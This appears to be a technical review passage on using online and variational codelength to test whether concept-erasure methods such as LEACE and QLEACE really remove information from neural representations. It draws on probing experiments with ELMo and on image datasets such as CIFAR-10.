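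Online coding meets another condition by design, since each probe trains only on labels that the sender has already transmitted. The condition fails if the experimenter uses the labels to be coded to choose the learning rate or the eraser. Grünwald points out that someone who has seen the data can always design a code that sends it in a single bit. Trying several analyses and reporting the best causes a milder version of this problem. With ten planned analyses, the probability that at least one saves k bits is at most ten times as high as with one, which is equivalent to losing at most 3.3 bits of evidence. This loss hardly affects a saving of 178 bits but would undermine a saving of 6.

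A variational codelength can provide the same kind of evidence, even though its probe trains on all the labels, because the codelength includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. But the inequality does not strictly apply to Voita and Titov's variational codelengths, because the probabilities in their prior don't add up to one.

### Testing independence as the data arrive

Ryabko and Schmidhuber (2007) built a statistical test on the same idea in *Using Data Compressors to Construct Rank Tests*. They sorted two samples of numbers together and wrote 0 for each value from one sample and 1 for each value from the other. If a compressor could shorten the resulting string, they rejected the hypothesis that both samples came from the same distribution. For erasure, the corresponding hypothesis is that men's and women's representations have the same distribution, which is equivalent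 to the representations being independent of gender.

Lhéritier and Cazals developed a test in 2018 that closely resembles online codelength. As *Advanced Tutorial* (2025) describes it, the class frequencies are known and a classifier estimates the probability of each label. The experimenter divides the known frequency of each example's label by the classifier's probability for it, then multiplies these ratios together. If the classifier learns only from earlier examples, the product is $2^{-k}$, where k is the number of bits saved so far. The product is also a valid p-value at any moment, so the experimenter can check it continuously and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Rejecting independence at the 5% level requires saving 4.3 bits.

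*Safe Testing* (2019) places such tests in a general theory of E-variables, quantities that are never negative and average at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The ratio $Q/P_0$ is one of these. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), the resulting p-value is conservative and usually gives somewhat less evidence than a standard one. But an experimenter who finds a suggestive result can collect new data and add the savings together while keeping the same limit on false alarms, which ordinary p-values don't allow.

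Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, describe a practical weakness of the test in terms of gambling. A player starts with one unit of money and bets on each label before seeing it. If the representations are independent of the labels, the player can't expect to make money, so growing wealth is evidence against independence. Lhéritier and Cazals's test in effect has the player bet everything according to the classifier's probabilities each time, so a few overconfident predictions can lose nearly all the money. In the invented example, the early probes use 72 bits more than the uniform code, which leaves the player with $2^{-72}$ of the original stake.

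Podkopaev and Ramdas instead adjust the fraction they stake according to how well the predictor has done so far. In coding terms, this is the same as mixing the probe's probabilities with the class frequencies, so that a poor probe adds few bits to the codelength. They prove that their test eventually detects any dependence that the predictor can learn, under much weaker assumptions than the earlier tests needed.

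They also compare two kinds of bet. If the player bets only on whether the predictor's guess is right, wealth grows at a rate proportional to the square of the predictor's advantage over 50%. If the bet also depends on the predictor's confidence, the growth depends on how confident the predictor is when it is right. The difference is large when a strong signal is confined to a few people. Suppose an eraser fails completely for 1% of 10,000 people in a balanced dataset and works perfectly for everyone else. An ideal probe's accuracy is 50.5%, and its 50 extra correct answers are only one standard deviation above chance. But the same probe saves a full bit for each of the 100 people for whom the eraser failed, and a saving of 100 bits is overwhelming evidence that information remains. The compression would still be only 1.01, which makes the failure look harmless.

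### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose and colleagues proved that when all classes have the same mean, no linear predictor can do better than the best constant predictor under any convex loss. This includes log loss, so LEACE's guarantee applies directly to codelength.

For a linear probe with fixed weights, replacing each person's representation with the mean for their class cannot raise the expected log loss, because log loss is a convex function of the probe's linear scores. If all classes have the same mean, the probe then gives everyone the same prediction. The best constant prediction is the class frequencies, whose expected loss equals that of the class-prior code. The original probe therefore needs at least that many bits per label on average, whatever its weights.

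The online code uses a sequence of such probes. If the class means are equal in the population, a linear probe has no expected saving over the class-prior code on any block, and the total codelength will usually be longer than that of the class-prior code because the probes fit noise.

Linear codelength is therefore close to useless for finding out what LEACE left behind, and the informative test uses nonlinear probes. Suppose a representation is a single number, −1 or 1 for men and −3 or 3 for women, with equal probability in each case. Both means are 0, so a linear probe doesn't shorten the code. A probe that could use the number's square would identify everyone's gender and, with balanced classes, shorten the code by a full bit per label after a few examples.

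If a linear probe still saves bits after LEACE, the problem is different. LEACE estimates the means from a sample, and means that are equal in that sample may differ among new people, especially in a different kind of text. As with the nurses earlier, means that are equal in the whole population may also differ within one profession.

### Information that a particular probe can use

The LEACE theorem and the mutual-information limit are connected through what Xu and colleagues called predictive V-information in 2020, where V is a family of predictors. It measures usable information, meaning how much the representations can help the best predictor in that family. Belrose and colleagues use it to define the goal of erasure. For log loss, it is the difference between the lowest expected loss of a constant prediction and the lowest expected loss that any member of the family achieves using the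 representations:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H(Y) - \inf_{q \in V}\, \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(Y \mid X)]$$

In the example with the numbers −3, −1, 1 and 3, the information usable by linear probes is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit. No probe in a family has a lower expected loss than the best one, so the expected saving from online coding obeys

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{saving}]}{n} \;\le\; I_V(X \to Y) \;\le\; I(X;Y)$$

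The codelength saving differs from the usable information because the probe has to be learned. This gap shrinks if training finds better probes as the data grow. Usable information also differs from mutual information because the probe family is limited, and more data won't close that gap. If a saving disappears after erasure, the codelength alone can't show whether the information is gone, is no longer usable by that family, or just takes more examples to learn.

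Even a real codelength saving does not necessarily mean that the eraser missed the part of the representation that encodes the concept. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Svete and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary language in which "go" is always singular and "walk" always plural. One direction in the representation encodes number and another encodes which verb it is. Erasing the number direction leaves 0.88 bits of information about number, because the verb determines the number. Removing that information would require erasing the verb as well. Similarly, if the representation of a biography still identifies someone as a surgeon after gender is erased, it still suggests that the person is a man. Guerner and colleagues therefore prefer a measure that treats the concept's own directions as statistically independent of the rest. By that measure, the single direction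 that LEACE finds contains roughly half of a language model's information about verb number.

The appropriate definition depends on the purpose. Someone trying to prevent discrimination may care about every clue to gender, including profession, while someone studying how a model represents grammar wants to know whether they have found the right direction. Codelength reflects every clue the probe can use.

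### When erasure makes the code shorter

If an eraser edits each representation without being given its label, the edited version can't contain more information about the label than the original did, because anyone with the original could apply the same edit. This is the data processing inequality. It applies to LEACE on new examples because LEACE uses labels only during fitting.

An eraser that receives each label as it edits can add information about that label to the representation. Suppose the representations are whole numbers, with a mean of 0.3 for women and 0.1 for men. Subtracting each person's class mean makes the averages equal, but every positive number now ends in .7 for women and .9 for men. A nonlinear probe can now detect gender from these decimals, though gender may have been almost undetectable before.

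The data processing inequality applies to mutual information but not to usable information or codelength. Squaring the numbers in the earlier example adds no information, but it turns −1 and 1 into 1, and −3 and 3 into 9, and a linear probe can separate 1 from 9 perfectly. An eraser may also make the concept easier to separate by accident. It may also remove directions that are irrelevant to the concept, which leaves the probe with less to learn.

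Erasure can shorten the codelength even as it removes information. In an invented case with 10,000 balanced labels, the representations have 768 dimensions before erasure, and linear probes can use 0.3 bits of information per label. By the approximation above, the codelength is about 7,000 bits for the labels plus 5,100 for learning, or 12,100 in total. The eraser removes a third of the usable information, but it also confines the representations to 68 dimensions, so the probe has only 69 weights to learn. The codelength is now 8,000 bits plus about 460, or 8,460. It has fallen by more than 3,600 bits and is now well below the 10,000 bits needed to encode the labels without a probe. Experiments with image data, described later, found that erasure can make learning easier in practice.

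A shorter code after erasure therefore doesn't prove that the eraser added information, and the difference between the two codelengths doesn't measure how much the eraser removed. But the saving after erasure still proves that at least that much information remains.

### What excess description length adds

Excess description length was introduced earlier as a way to separate the part of a codelength due to learning from the part due to the labels. Donoway and colleagues developed it to find out whether fine-tuning a language model brings out an ability it already had or teaches it a new one. Erasure raises a similar question about whether a few labelled examples are enough to recover the concept or a probe has to learn it almost from scratch.

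Their proof that the excess can't be negative on average assumes independent examples, test data from the same distribution, and training steps that don't increase the expected loss on new data. A high learning rate, memorisation or training for too long can break the last condition. They show that the excess depends on the training algorithm, so a comparison before and after erasure must use the same one. The order of the examples also affects individual results, so they recommend using the same order throughout or averaging over several orders.

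In 2021, Whitney and colleagues proposed an earlier measure, surplus description length, which subtracts the loss of the best probe in the family instead of the final probe's held-out loss. That best probe's loss is usually unknown. Excess description length is never larger than surplus description length, and the two are equal if training finds the best probe.

Donoway and colleagues conclude that a substantially positive excess must mean the data contain something to learn, because the excess should be zero on average for random labels. They report that it fell almost to zero when they shuffled the labels in their fine-tuning experiments. But their argument assumes that predictions on random labels start near uniform and that the loss on new data stays the same. Online coding often violates these assumptions because it trains a new probe on very few examples. In the invented example, the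 shuffled labels took 10,120 bits. If the final probe had learned to predict 50% for everyone, its held-out loss would be 1 bit per label and the excess would be 120 bits, even though the probes would have learned only to be less confident and nothing about gender. The excess of 222 bits after erasure should therefore be compared with those 120 bits.

A small excess is also ambiguous, because the probe may have had nothing to learn or may have learned the concept from the first few examples. The held-out loss distinguishes these cases. It stays near the class-prior code if the concept is gone and falls well below it if the concept is easy to recover.

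### What prequential regret adds

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* addresses a different question, which is how much information about the labels ends up in the trained weights. Its measure, prequential regret, is the online codelength minus the final model's loss on its own training labels. Let $\mathbf{X}$ be all the representations, $\mathbf{Y}$ all the labels and $\theta$ the trained weights. The theorem states that

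$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \;\ge\; I(\theta; \mathbf{Y} \mid \mathbf{X}) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

where $P$ is the true distribution of the labels given the representations and $Q$ is the distribution implied by the sequence of online predictions. The first term is the description length of the weights, measured against the range of weights that the same training procedure would produce from other possible labels. With a fixed random seed, it equals the uncertainty about the final weights for someone who knows the representations and the procedure but not the labels.

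The theorem requires the trained model to assign the actual labels at least as high a probability as someone inferring them from the weights would. This condition is plausible when a network fits its training data closely but many different sets of labels would have led to the same weights. It fails when the model fits poorly, or when it memorises so thoroughly that its weights almost identify the labels. The paper acknowledges that nobody can check the condition directly for realistic networks.

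Instead, it tests whether regret predicts how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. Across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.92. On the harder CIFAR-100, three of 99 networks had negative regret, so their regret couldn't be an upper bound on any description length. All three had training accuracy below 25%.

Probes for an erased concept often fail the condition because they are either so simple that they barely fit the labels or so flexible that they memorise them. Even where the theorem holds, a large regret may only reflect memorised labels, so it is not evidence of residual concept information. In the CIFAR experiments, the networks with the largest regret typically had the largest drop in performance on new images.

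## Controlled tests on labels whose structure is known

A codelength measured after erasure is hard to check because nobody knows in advance how much of the concept is left. Voita and Titov tested their method on labels whose structure they knew, using unerased representations from ELMo, a language model released in 2018. ELMo has three layers. Layer 0 gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs, and layers 1 and 2 combine that vector with information from the rest of the sentence.

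### Real tags and random tags

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that an accurate probe might have learned the task with little help from the representations. Their real task was to tag each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. In the matching control task, every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it throughout, so "love" might be an adverb in every sentence. Knowing one word's tag doesn't help predict another's, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

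On ELMo's layer 1, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons got 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random ones right. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right but only 71.2% of the random ones. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity, and recommended probes with a large gap. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, did not reliably widen it. Cutting the hidden layer to ten neurons widened it from 4.5 points to 16.6, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

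Voita and Titov tested whether codelength could separate the two tasks without any such tuning. They chose a low-selectivity probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and trained it on 950,028 tagged words from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences. Codelengths are in kilobits (thousands of bits).

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real | Online code, random | Variational code, real | Variational code, random |
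|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, accuracy and codelength rank the two tasks in opposite order. Accuracy was 2.6 points higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the online code for the random tags was 75% longer. Voita and Titov conclude that codelength gets this ranking right.

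### Both sets of tags were in the representations

Accuracy ranked the real and random tags correctly at layer 0 if the question is how far the representations determine the labels. Layer 0 has one vector for each word, and the random tag depends only on the word, so the vector fully determines it. The vector can't always determine the real tag, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb and layer 0 has no context to show which. Codelength reflected how hard the labels were to learn, so a longer code after erasure doesn't show that the concept is gone.

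Other researchers have criticised control tasks without reference to erasure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make a fairly trivial task that looks nothing like language. The best model for it memorises the tags and predicts the most frequent one for words it hasn't seen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that test it was the least selective probe in the paper, but another experiment in the paper had suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that a random labelling can't be encoded in the representations.

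The shuffle described earlier is a better control for erasure because it breaks every connection between representation and label. Voita and Titov's random tags break the connection between words but keep the one between each word and its tag.

### Where the extra bits went

Voita and Titov pruned the variational probes during training, and the final sizes show how much harder the random tags were to describe. Each probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. For the real tags at layer 0, training kept 406 inputs and hidden layers of 33 and 49 neurons. For the random tags, it kept 427 inputs and hidden layers of 214 and 137 neurons. Counting the connections to the 45 outputs, each probe began with about 2 million weights and ended with about 17,000 for the real tags and 127,000 for the random ones. The codelength for the model was several times larger for the random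 tags, and splitting the online code into its two parts gave a similar result.

Donoway and colleagues point out that an online code has no penalty for a probe's complexity, since the sender never transmits the model. Results in Voita and Titov's appendix support this. When they shrank both hidden layers from 1,000 neurons to 50, the online code for the random tags at layer 0 grew from 302 kilobits to 416, because the larger probe was better at memorising. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), however, adopts the online code partly because it "accounts for the probe's complexity".

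### Trained and untrained layers

In a second test, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's layer 0 and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices, which mix information from different words but are not trained on language. Probes then predicted labels for seven tasks, from parts of speech to semantic roles. The table shows the largest dataset, with 2,070,382 part-of-speech labels, and the smallest, with 6,851 labels for the relation between two words, such as that between a shaman and the herbs he uses.

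| Task and representation | Accuracy | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, layer 0 | 91.3% | 462 | 483 |
| Parts of speech, trained layer 1 | 97.8% | 192 | 209 |
| Parts of speech, random layer 1 | 95.7% | 294 | 273 |
| Relations, layer 0 | 55.8% | 15.9 | 11.5 |
| Relations, trained layer 1 | 75.2% | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Relations, random layer 1 | 69.1% | 11.8 | 9.7 |

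Even the random layers did better than layer 0, because they bring in context, and the trained layers did better still. The online code was shorter for the trained layer than for the random one in all fourteen comparisons, which covered seven tasks at two layers each.

Accuracy was also higher for the trained layer in all fourteen comparisons, so codelength revealed nothing in this test that accuracy had not. The variational code ranked the two layers incorrectly in one comparison. On coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), it needed 56.8 kilobits for the trained layer 2 and 54.3 for the random one.

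Voita and Titov argue that codelength shows the difference more clearly than accuracy does. The online code grew by 53%, from 192 to 294 kilobits, while accuracy on parts of speech fell from 97.8% to 95.7%. But some of codelength's apparent advantage comes from reporting accuracy instead of the error rate, which almost doubled, from 2.2% to 4.3%.

### Ten probes and five seeds

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with random tags using ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 1,000, 500, 250, 100 or 50 neurons. At layer 0, eight of the probes were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. The exceptions were the two probes with 50 neurons per layer, which had less capacity to memorise. Both codes were shorter for the real tags with all ten probes.

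The order of the two tasks was therefore stable, but the codelengths were less so. At layer 0, the online code ranged from 163 to 173 kilobits for the real tags and from 275 to 438 kilobits for the random tags. The choice of probe mattered much more for labels that were hard to learn, and a concept that survives erasure is more likely to be hard to learn.

They also ran the default probe with five random seeds. Layers 1 and 2 have almost the same accuracy on real tags, so which one scored higher depended on the seed. With seed 1, accuracy was 97.48% at layer 1 and 97.31% at layer 2, while with seed 0 it was 97.38% and 97.48%. Layer 1 had a clearly shorter codelength with all five seeds.

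A stable ranking may still be wrong. Voita and Titov acknowledge that nobody knows the true order of these two layers, and Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure ranks them in the opposite order, with 31.4 points at layer 2 and 26.0 at layer 1 for a linear probe.

### How closely the two codes agree

For the real tags at layer 0, the variational code was 163 kilobits long and the online code 173. Voita and Titov were surprised that the two lengths were so close, because Blier and Ollivier had found variational codes far longer than online ones for networks trained to classify images.

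| Image dataset | Uniform code (kilobits) | Best variational code | Best online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 199 | 22.2 | 4.10 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 166 | 89.0 | 45.3 |

(Blier and Ollivier's text gives 24.1 kilobits for the variational code on MNIST, where their table has 22.2.)

Voita and Titov suggest that the choice of variational method may be the cause. Blier and Ollivier gave each weight an independent normal distribution, while Voita and Titov used the self-pruning layers. This explanation is plausible, but Voita and Titov call it speculation, and they did not try Blier and Ollivier's method on ELMo.

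Blier and Ollivier considered several causes without settling on one. Training might not have found the best distribution over the weights, or independent normal distributions might be too crude to describe what the network had learned. The exact Bayesian code, which nobody can compute for such networks, might itself be longer than the online code. In theory, the codes should converge as data accumulate, but only under strong assumptions that deep networks don't usually meet.

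In the image comparison, the best variational results came from small networks and the best online results from much larger ones, so some of the gap may be due to the networks rather than the codes. Training a probe on ELMo is also easier than training a network from pixels, because the representations already largely separate the classes. The variational code therefore has fewer weights to describe, so a poor approximation probably can't add as many bits.

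Even on ELMo, the two codelengths agree less closely than the figures for layer 0 suggest. The online code was 17% longer than the variational code for the random tags at layer 2, and 38% longer for relations at layer 0. The codes also rank the trained layers differently for both named entities and relations, with the variational code shorter at layer 1 and the online code very slightly shorter at layer 2. The two methods tend to differ more when the labels are hard to learn or there are few of them.

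### Later studies

Much of the later work assumes the method is valid. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), for example, uses the online code because results from ordinary probes depend so much on the experimental setup. A few studies report codelength alongside another measure, which gives some idea of whether codelength adds any information.

The test closest to erasure in size and difficulty is *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022). It probed language models for the gender and age of a text's author, using about 5,300 product reviews for each attribute and samples of 20,000 posts from several social media sources. Some signals were weak. F1 was around 81% for the gender of public figures on Facebook but only 57% for members of Congress. Online codelength and F1 showed the same trends across models, which Lauscher and colleagues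 took as confirming their approach. It also means codelength revealed no general pattern that F1 had missed, even on weak signals.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, used the variational code. They trained language models of five sizes with ten seeds each and probed them for seven linguistic properties during training. To make the codelengths comparable, they divided each one by the codelength for the same model before training. This ratio and the F1 score both began to improve after about 1,000 training steps and levelled off at around 10,000. They differed at the end of training, though. F1 rose with model size on all kinds of task, while the ratio ended at similar values for every size on syntactic tasks such as part-of-speech tagging.

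*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* compares online codelength with an estimate of mutual information. The task is to predict whether a language model took its answer from a supplied passage or from memory, using the importance scores of a few words in the passage. With some scoring methods, about 91% of the uncertainty remained, so the signal was often weak. The two measures again showed similar trends. But each input was only a handful of numbers, and mutual information is much easier to estimate from so few numbers than from a vector of several hundred.

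The stability may not hold when the number of labels changes. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, construct a case in which one representation has the shorter code when labels are scarce and another does when they are plentiful. Voita and Titov varied the probe and the seed but kept the number of labels in each task fixed, so their checks could not have exposed such a reversal.

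### Fainter signals and smaller datasets

Voita and Titov's results apply only partly to erasure. Their ten probes were all the same kind of network, differing only in width and depth. None was linear, and none was a kernel method like the support vector machine that missed what a small network found after INLP. Stable results across these ten are therefore weak evidence that different families of probe would agree on an erased representation.

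The signals were also very strong. The online code for the real tags at layer 0 needed less than 0.2 bits per label, compared with about 5.5 for the uniform code. In the earlier invented example of an erased representation, the total saving was only 0.018 bits per label. A difference of 10 kilobits between the online and variational codes is small relative to a uniform code of more than 5,000 kilobits, but over 950,028 labels it is about 0.01 bits per label, more than half the saving in the invented example.

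The problem is worse with fewer labels. For relations at layer 1, the two codes differ by 0.8 kilobits over 6,851 labels, or about 0.12 bits per label, which is more than six times the saving in the example. Using the same code before and after erasure would cancel some of this difference, but not all of it, because the gap between the codes changes with the difficulty of the labels, and erasure makes the labels harder to learn.

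A carefully chosen control can make a faint signal more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still did better on the real labels than the control probes did on the shuffled ones.

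The same idea would work for the erased biographies. Shuffling gender only among people in the same profession keeps the link between gender and profession but breaks any other link to gender. If the real labels take fewer bits to encode than the shuffled ones, and the difference is larger than the variation between shuffles, the representations contain information about gender beyond what can be predicted from profession.

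## Controlled erasure of means and covariances in image data

Voita and Titov knew how their labels were built, but they didn't erase anything. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) removed known statistics from image datasets and measured the online codelength of the class labels before and after the removal. The representation is the image itself, a vector of pixel values. The concept is the image's class, such as ship or frog, and the probe is a whole network trained from scratch.

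Belrose and others reported in 2024 that networks learn simple statistics of their data before complicated ones. Early in training, networks did well on synthetic images that matched only the simple statistics of the real ones, but they later lost this ability. Quirke and Belrose reversed the experiment by training networks on images whose simple statistics no longer differed between classes. They weren't trying to audit erasure, but their experiment is useful for judging codelength because the mathematics specifies what each closed-form eraser removes.

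### Four ways to edit the images

LEACE gives every class the same mean, which defeats all linear classifiers. Quirke and Belrose extended the theorem to polynomials. With two classes, a quadratic classifier computes a score of the form

$$x^\top A x + b^\top x + c$$

so it can use squares and products of pixel values as well as the values themselves. They proved that no quadratic classifier can beat a constant guess if all classes have the same mean and the same covariance, which describes how much the pixel values vary and how they vary together. For log loss the converse also holds, so equalising the means and covariances is both sufficient and necessary.

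QLEACE (quadratic LEACE) equalises both. It uses a different transformation for each class, so it needs the label of every image it edits. For class $k$, with mean $m_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, the transformation is

$$T_k(x) = \Sigma_k^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_k^{1/2}\,\bar{\Sigma}\,\Sigma_k^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_k^{-1/2}\,(x - m_k) + \bar{m}$$

where $\bar{m}$ and $\bar{\Sigma}$ are the mean and covariance that all classes will share. Quirke and Belrose chose these with results from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, so that the images change as little as possible in average squared distance.

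The formula is much simpler when each example is a single number. It stretches or shrinks each class around its mean until its standard deviation equals the weighted average of the classes' original standard deviations. In the earlier example, men had −1 or 1 and women had −3 or 3. LEACE would change nothing, since both means are already 0. QLEACE would double the men's numbers and multiply the women's by two thirds, so everyone would have −2 or 2 and no probe could tell them apart. Two classes of images, however, can have the same mean and covariance but still differ in many other ways.

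ALF-QLEACE (approximate label-free QLEACE) applies one transformation to all images. After running LEACE, it finds the direction in which some class's covariance differs most from the average and deletes that direction from every image. It then recalculates the covariances and repeats. The paper's example shows a picture of a ship after the method has deleted 15 directions. Deleting every direction would equalise the covariances perfectly but leave no image, so the method stops early and some quadratic information survives.

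The gradient-based method uses numerical optimisation to adjust the pixels of the original images. It reduces the differences between the class means and between the class covariances while penalising distance from the originals. Quirke and Belrose tuned the balance between these two goals until almost no quadratic information was left. The method produces an edited dataset but no eraser that can be applied to new images.

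LEACE and ALF-QLEACE don't use the label of the image they are editing, so by the data processing inequality they can't add information about the class. QLEACE can add such information because it does use the label. Quirke and Belrose say the gradient-based method doesn't have this problem, and they didn't observe it, but the inequality doesn't rule it out because the optimisation uses the labels to calculate the class means and covariances.

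People can still recognise the images easily after LEACE or gradient-based editing. QLEACE and ALF-QLEACE make them harder to recognise.

### Networks, datasets and the learning curve

Quirke and Belrose ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, the newer CIFARNet, and Street View House Numbers (SVHN). On all three datasets, they trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which take the pixels as one long list, and LeNets, which are small convolutional networks with a similar number of weights. On CIFAR-10 they also trained two modern architectures, the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and the transformer Swin V2. They varied the width and depth of the networks and averaged the results over five random seeds.

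Larger networks often need different training settings, which could distort a comparison across sizes. The experiments therefore used a parametrisation designed to let the best settings for a narrow network carry over to a wider one. They also used random crops and flips of the training images, a common way to add variety. Cropping and flipping are linear, so they can't restore differences that the erasers removed.

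Their codelength is the area under a learning curve that plots log loss on separate validation images against training set size. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) also describes online codelength as this kind of area. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains the link to simplicity by describing a simple model as one that needs few examples to learn.

The strict definition in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* uses the loss on the next block of training labels instead. If the validation images come from the same distribution, the two should agree on average. But the area is not the length of a message that encodes a particular set of labels, so the limit on chance savings described earlier doesn't directly apply to it.

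### Results on normalised CIFAR-10

Quirke and Belrose give exact figures for CIFAR-10 images that they normalised before erasure, so that each pixel value had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset.

| Images | MLP | LeNet | ConvNeXt V2 | Swin V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.14 ± 0.05 | 5.62 ± 0.02 | 5.09 ± 0.09 | 8.18 ± 0.03 |
| LEACE | 8.49 ± 0.10 | 6.59 ± 0.28 | 5.20 ± 0.15 | 9.00 ± 0.13 |
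| ALF-QLEACE | 8.94 ± 0.14 | 6.83 ± 0.11 | 4.92 ± 0.05 | 8.67 ± 1.20 |
| Gradient-based | 10.02 ± 0.08 | 8.71 ± 0.09 | 5.37 ± 0.02 | 9.29 ± 0.06 |
| QLEACE | 11.41 ± 0.00 | 8.68 ± 0.24 | 1.67 ± 0.20 | 9.08 ± 0.13 |

The caption of the original table describes these numbers as increases, but the figures for unedited images show that they are totals. The table gives no unit, but the most likely one is 10,000 nats. A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the uniform codelength in this unit would be 11.51, just above the largest figure in the table. The figures can't be bits per label, because guessing among ten equally common classes takes only 3.32 bits. Percentage changes don't depend on this inference about the unit.

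The unedited totals range from 5.09 for the ConvNeXt to 8.18 for the Swin, although the images and labels are the same. A single total is therefore a poor measure of how much information the images contain.

With an MLP, LEACE lengthens the code by 19%, ALF-QLEACE by 25%, gradient-based editing by 40% and QLEACE by 60%. This is roughly the order of how much linear and quadratic information each method removes, as one would hope from a measure of erasure. The MLP's codelength after LEACE is still well below the likely uniform codelength, so much of the class information was never in the means.

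QLEACE seems to leave the MLP with almost nothing to learn. Its total of 11.41 is within 1% of the inferred uniform code and hardly varies between seeds, as expected if every network ended up guessing. The remaining gap of 0.10 is about 1,400 bits. A real saving of that size would be strong evidence of residual information, but the gap could easily come from the calculation. For example, if the total included only 49,500 labels, the uniform code would be 11.40 and the saving would vanish.

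The same QLEACE edit shortens the ConvNeXt's code by 67%, from 5.09 to 1.67. An auditor who had tested only MLPs would have thought that information about the class was nearly gone, even though the edit made the class much easier for a ConvNeXt to learn.

### Backfiring

Quirke and Belrose define "backfiring" as a network eventually reaching a lower loss on the edited data than on the original because the edit has added new information about the class to the data's higher-order statistics. These statistics are patterns that depend on more than means and covariances.

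An invented example shows how an edit can add a clue to the class that wasn't in the original data. Suppose one pixel takes values from 0 to 255 and has a mean of 128 in two equally common classes, but its standard deviation is 40 for ships and 60 for frogs. QLEACE would give both classes a standard deviation of 50 by stretching the ships' values by a quarter and shrinking the frogs' by a sixth. The pixel could then reach about 287 for a ship but only 234 for a frog, so any value above 234 would have to come from a ship. No such threshold existed in the original values. A quadratic classifier still couldn't do better than chance, but a network that could represent a sharp threshold might.

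The possible pixel values of a full image form a box with thousands of dimensions. QLEACE stretches and tilts this box differently for each class, and a flexible enough network can learn to recognise the shapes. Quirke and Belrose say this is why QLEACE may add label information, but they don't identify the pattern that the ConvNeXts learned. Convolution alone doesn't explain the difference, because LeNets are also convolutional and QLEACE lengthened their code by 54%. QLEACE also backfired on CIFARNet in all the MLPs with two or three layers, so the problem isn't limited to modern architectures.

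QLEACE at first slowed learning in the ConvNeXts and Swins more than any other method, and their loss was higher on images edited with QLEACE than on images edited with LEACE. After about 16 epochs, or passes through the training data, the loss on the QLEACE images dropped sharply and ended below the loss on unedited images.

The ConvNeXt can have the shortest code in the table despite such a late drop because epochs measure training time, while codelength depends on how many examples the network needs to learn the pattern. A network can learn the pattern from a small set of images but need many passes through them. If the inferred unit is right, the ConvNeXt's total codelength of 1.67 is only enough to encode the labels of about 7,250 images by guessing. Even if all later labels added nothing to the total, the network must have begun to do better than guessing with less than 15% of the dataset.

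Codelength dropped mainly because QLEACE gave networks a shortcut that made the class easier to learn, not because it added much mutual information between the images and the class. A person can name the class of nearly any unedited CIFAR-10 photograph, so there was little uncertainty left to remove. The shortcut increases usable information, and codelength drops only for networks that can use it.

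EleutherAI, both authors' research group, had already described backfiring after a simpler edit. That edit, Oracle LEACE, equalises only the class means, and it uses each example's label to make a smaller change than ordinary LEACE does. For two equally common classes, it moves every example by half the distance between the class means, in opposite directions for the two classes. In preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

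EleutherAI suspected that Oracle LEACE would be more useful for editing the activations of a trained model, because a frozen model's later layers can't adapt to the traces of the edit. This reasoning is sound for studying the model's behaviour but doesn't apply to measuring codelength, because the probe trains on the edited representations and can learn those traces. A later EleutherAI post derives a version that doesn't need the label, but it requires an accurate estimate of each class's probability given the representation, which is hard to get in high dimensions.

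### Lower final loss, longer code

QLEACE also backfired on the Swins. In the training curves for CIFAR-10, those trained on QLEACE images finished with a lower loss than those trained on unedited images, which never happened with LEACE. Their codelength still rose on normalised images, from 8.18 to 9.08 with QLEACE and to 9.00 with LEACE, so someone looking only at codelength would have concluded that the two edits made the class about equally hard to learn.

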